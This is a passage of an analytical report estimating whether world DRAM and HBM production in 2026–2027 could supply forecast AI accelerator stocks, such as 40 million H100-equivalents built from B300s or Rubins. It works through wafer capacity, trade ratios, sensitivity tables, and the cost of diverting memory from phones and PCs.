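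If the 40 EB are actual gigabytes, HBM's 9% share comes to 3.6 EB and other DRAM to 36.4 EB. At a trade ratio of three, the HBM is equivalent to 10.8 EB of DDR5, which brings the total to about 47 DDR5-equivalent EB. If the 40 EB are already DDR5-equivalent, actual output is lower than 40 EB.

Wafer counts provide a check on this conversion. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate capacity at the four largest DRAM makers, including CXMT, China's leading producer. The table shows their estimates in thousands of wafers a month.

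| | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 15 | 720 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 60 | 595 | 60 | 90 |
| Micron | 30 | 385 | 90 | 115 |
| CXMT | 85 | 350 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 190 | 2,050 | 270 | 395 |

Wang and colleagues also expect CXMT's 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to be about 17% of the world total, which leaves roughly 150,000 for smaller makers. World capacity would then be about 2.2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025) supports this estimate by putting OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month at nearly 40% of world output, which implies a total of at least 2.25 million.

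Capacity averages about 2.1 million wafers a month over 2026, or 25 million for the year. HBM uses around a fifth of them. The other 20 million wafers yield about 1,820 GB each if the 40 EB are actual gigabytes, or 1,600 GB each if they are DDR5-equivalents.

Both yields are low for modern DRAM. TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* measured early 16-gigabit DDR5 dies from the three big makers at 66 to 75 mm². At a 90% yield, a wafer of those dies holds between 1,550 and 1,770 usable GB, while a wafer of Samsung's newer 1b LPDDR5X holds about 3,350 GB. The world average should be between these figures, because factories still make a lot of older DRAM. CXMT, for example, had about 13% of the world's wafer capacity in 2025 but only 9% of its bits, according to Wang and colleagues. An average of 2,500 GB for ordinary wafers would give a total output of around 55 EB.

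An estimate from HBM sales gives a lower total. The HBM market was worth $35 billion in 2025. At the 2026 average price of $13.40 per GB, that would buy 2.6 EB, or slightly less if prices were higher in 2025. HBM was about 8% of DRAM bits at the end of 2025, so total DRAM output was around 33 EB. Growth of 15–24% would bring it to 37–40 EB in 2026.

The 40 EB are therefore most likely actual gigabytes, equal to about 47 DDR5-equivalent EB, though the wafer counts allow for a higher total. Commercial Times also wrote that DRAM capacity grows by only 10–15% a year, which is close to the roughly 12% growth in wafers that Wang and colleagues expect in 2027. TrendForce's 24% growth in bits is higher because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer.

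The newspaper's estimate of AI's share is less reliable. It put AI's demand for fast memory at about 3 EB by adding up workloads: 1.5 EB for running models at the largest companies (half of it a safety margin), 0.8 EB for Meta, Apple and China, and 0.5 EB for training. It then counted each EB of HBM as 4 EB and each EB of GDDR7 as 1.7 EB, which brought the total to about 8 EB, or nearly 20% of the world's 40 EB. That total is possible only if more than half of the 3 EB is GDDR7. If all of it were HBM, the total would be 12 EB, or 30%.

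### Forty million H100-equivalents

The table converts the example using each chip's BF16 speed, counting a B300 as 2.53 H100s and a Rubin as 4.04. It covers only HBM and leaves out replacements and packaging losses. The last two columns compare the result with world output in 2026 under both readings of the 40 EB.

| Assumption | Accelerators, million | HBM, EB | DDR5-equivalent EB at 3:1 | Share of 40 EB | Share of 47 EB |
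|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB per H100-equivalent | 40 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 24% | 20% |
| B300s | 15.8 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 34% | 29% |
| Rubins | 9.9 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 21% | 18% |
| 40 million physical chips with 288 GB | 40 | 11.5 | 34.6 | 86% | 73% |

Counting wafers directly gives lower shares. At 0.30 wafers each, the Rubins' HBM takes 3 million wafers, or 12% of the year's 25 million. The B300s' HBM takes 4.6 million, or 18%. These shares are lower because the per-chip wafer estimates are based on around 1,000 good gigabytes per HBM wafer, while 3.6 EB from 5 million wafers is only 720 GB per wafer. Either HBM yields are worse than 60%, or makers don't use all their HBM capacity, or the world produces more than 40 EB. The Rubins would take between an eighth and a fifth of world DRAM production.

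Forty million H100-equivalents is not much more than the industry would add in a year at recent growth rates. Epoch AI has estimated growth of 2.6 times over the past year and 3.3 times a year since 2022. At those rates, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would increase by between 24 and 35 million in a year.

This allows a rough test of the method. Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Suppose 60% of the new computing power came from B300s, with 114 GB per H100-equivalent, and the rest from chips like Google's Ironwood, with about 77 GB. The average would be 99 GB, and the new computing power would need 2.4 to 3.4 EB of HBM. That is below the 3.6 EB memory makers are producing, roughly as expected, since chip designers buy nearly all of it and hold some in stock.

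### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the Rubin case of 8.6 DDR5-equivalent EB. The rows are ordered by the size of the effect.

| Change | DDR5-equivalent EB | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Rubin's FP4 rate with the H100's FP8 rate | 2.0 | ÷ 4.4 |
| Read H100-equivalents as physical chips | 34.6 | × 4.0 |
| Count computing power in FP8 | 3.9 | ÷ 2.2 |
| Add 750 GB of LPDDR5X per Rubin | 16.0 | × 1.9 |
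| Use B300s instead of Rubins | 13.7 | × 1.6 |
| Fit 192 GB instead of 288 GB | 5.7 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Add 375 GB of LPDDR5X per Rubin | 12.3 | × 1.4 |
| Use a trade ratio of 4 | 11.4 | × 1.3 |
| Lose 5% of packages | 9.0 | × 1.05 |
| Replace chips after four years, with the stock growing 2.25 times a year | 8.9 | × 1.04 |

The unit and the number format matter most. Both depend on how the forecaster defined the compute stock, not on the memory itself, so a reader can often settle them by checking a footnote. Even with real data, it is easy to confuse chips with H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2026 put TPU shipments at 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. At 192 GB per chip, those shipments had 0.15 EB of HBM, but multiplying 192 GB by the number of H100-equivalents incorrectly gives 0.38 EB.

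Choosing between BF16 and FP8 changes the HBM requirement for Rubins but not for B300s, which need 4.6 EB in either format. The format therefore makes little difference in a scenario that ends in 2025 or early 2026, unless the forecaster uses FP4.

DRAM outside the package has the next largest effect, and scenarios usually leave it out. TrendForce reported in May 2026 that AI servers were moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four or fewer, with Nvidia's large racks at one for every two. Each CPU needs its own memory. Counting this memory also reduces the advantage of Rubins over B300s. The B300s with their Grace CPUs need 17.7 EB of DDR5-equivalent memory, compared with 12.3 EB for Rubins with the halved LPDDR5X and 16.0 EB with the full amount.

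Fitting each accelerator with 192 GB of HBM lowers total HBM demand by a third only if the scenario fixes the amount of computing power. If HBM supply is the limit, designers use the saved memory to make more accelerators.

The trade ratio, which people in the memory industry argue about most, has a fairly small effect here because a higher ratio also raises the DDR5-equivalent value of the HBM already in world output. Raising the ratio from three to four increases the Rubins' share of world output only from 18% to 22%.

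### Whether memory makers could supply it

A scenario that omits memory, or understates how much its chips need, may still require no more than the industry can make. The first test is whether HBM supply covers the scenario's HBM demand, because stacking equipment limits how quickly makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. If HBM supply grows 50–60% from 3.6 EB in 2026, it will reach 5.4 to 5.8 EB in 2027.

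Dean's forecast doesn't include the amount of HBM, but its 2027 production looks feasible. In it, chipmakers produce 60 million H100-equivalents that year, measured by total processing performance. B300s have 76 GB of HBM per H100-equivalent and Rubins have 33 GB, so the chips would need between 2.0 and 4.6 EB. If Rubin instead had the 768 GB in Dean's list and the BF16 speed of six H100s, as the forecast expects, the chips would need 7.7 EB, about a third more than the likely supply. The forecast's production therefore looks feasible partly because Nvidia put less memory in Rubin than Dean expected.

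Supplying 40 million H100-equivalents as B300s requires 4.6 EB of HBM, which is more than the 2026 supply but less than the 2027 supply. Assuming 80 GB per H100-equivalent understates this requirement and makes it appear to fit within the 2026 supply. If the 40 million are physical chips, they require 11.5 EB, about twice the 2027 supply.

Epoch's 2024 estimate covers a longer period. If HBM output grew by 30% a year after 2027, memory makers would produce about 41 EB from 2025 to 2030. The central estimate implies 500 million H100-equivalents, which would need 40 EB at 80 GB each, leaving almost nothing for replacements. The top of Epoch's range is 400 million H100-equivalents for one training run. On the same assumption about the developer's share, that implies a total of 2 billion, which would need 66 EB even at Rubin's 33 GB per H100-equivalent. Memory output would have to grow much faster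 to supply this, or chips would have to use less memory per H100-equivalent.

The supply of processor dies is also a limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as well as memory, although Dean and Epoch both thought factories for processor dies would have capacity to spare. Upcurious estimates that each gigawatt requires 55,000 of those wafers. At that rate, the 9.9 million Rubins, which would draw about 25 gigawatts, would need 1.4 million wafers, slightly more than the 1.3 million that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made in all of 2025. That may be too high for the Rubins alone. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so at a 60% yield, two dies per package would take 0.55 million wafers. Even so, one product would use a large part of TSMC's output, and additional HBM would be of little use without the processors.

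### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Over several years, memory makers can increase HBM supply by converting lines that now make ordinary DRAM. At a trade ratio of three, producing the 288 GB of HBM for one Rubin means giving up 864 GB of DDR5, enough to equip 54 PCs with 16 GB each or 108 phones with 8 GB each.

It is uncertain how much supply memory makers could divert from consumer products. CSIS projects that data centers will use about 70% of memory output in 2026, while Wang and colleagues expect servers and HBM to have "well more than 50%" of the DRAM market by the end of 2027. Phones, PCs, cars and everything else would then use 30% to 50% of DRAM, or 12 to 20 EB a year.

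Building the 40 million H100-equivalents from B300s in 2026 would require about 1 EB more HBM than makers produce. Converting enough wafers to HBM to cover the shortfall would remove 2.9 EB of ordinary DRAM, or 14% to 24% of what phones, PCs and other products outside data centers use, which would be painful but possible. Building the 40 million physical chips would require about 8 EB more HBM. Covering that would remove 24 EB of ordinary DRAM, more than all those products use.

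The declines in phone and laptop shipments that TrendForce expects for 2027 would free much less. If all buyers outside data centers used 9% less DRAM, roughly in line with those declines, they would release between 1.1 and 1.8 EB, enough for the HBM in 1.3 to 2.1 million Rubins. Makers could free more by putting less memory in each device.

New Chinese memory production could indirectly increase the supply of HBM. If CXMT sells more memory to phone and PC makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can use more of their wafers for HBM. The 70,000 wafers a month that CXMT plans to add in 2027 would produce roughly 0.9 EB a year at its current output per wafer, equal to the HBM of about a million Rubins. But Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to move 25,000 wafers a month to HBM that year for China's own AI chips, leaving less for others.

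These conversions are expensive because ordinary DRAM is now so profitable. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM makers took in $154.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If they shipped a quarter of the year's 40 EB, the average price was $15.50 per GB. TrendForce's full-year forecast of $618.7 billion gives the same average. This is plausible given that Digital Today reports a spot price of more than $10 per GB for LPDDR5.

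At $15.50 per GB, the 864 GB of DDR5 that a maker gives up to supply HBM for one Rubin would sell for about $13,400. That is more than the HBM would sell for even at the top of TrendForce's price range for 2027. The break-even price for HBM is about $5.80 per gigabit. If world output is closer to 55 EB, the average DRAM price is about $11 per GB and the break-even price falls to $4.20 per gigabit, which some buyers would probably pay.

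Higher bids have so far raised prices much more than output. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by 57%. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high-single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. TrendForce estimates a much smaller shortfall of 1–2% for 2026. If Wang and colleagues are right, phone and PC makers will have to compete harder for each wafer, and moving it to HBM will cost even more.

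Cloud companies would pay much of that price. According to Digital Today, SemiAnalysis expects memory to take about 30% of their capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. This estimate is well below TrendForce's 47%, but on either one, a scenario that assumes many more accelerators must also assume enough money to buy their memory.
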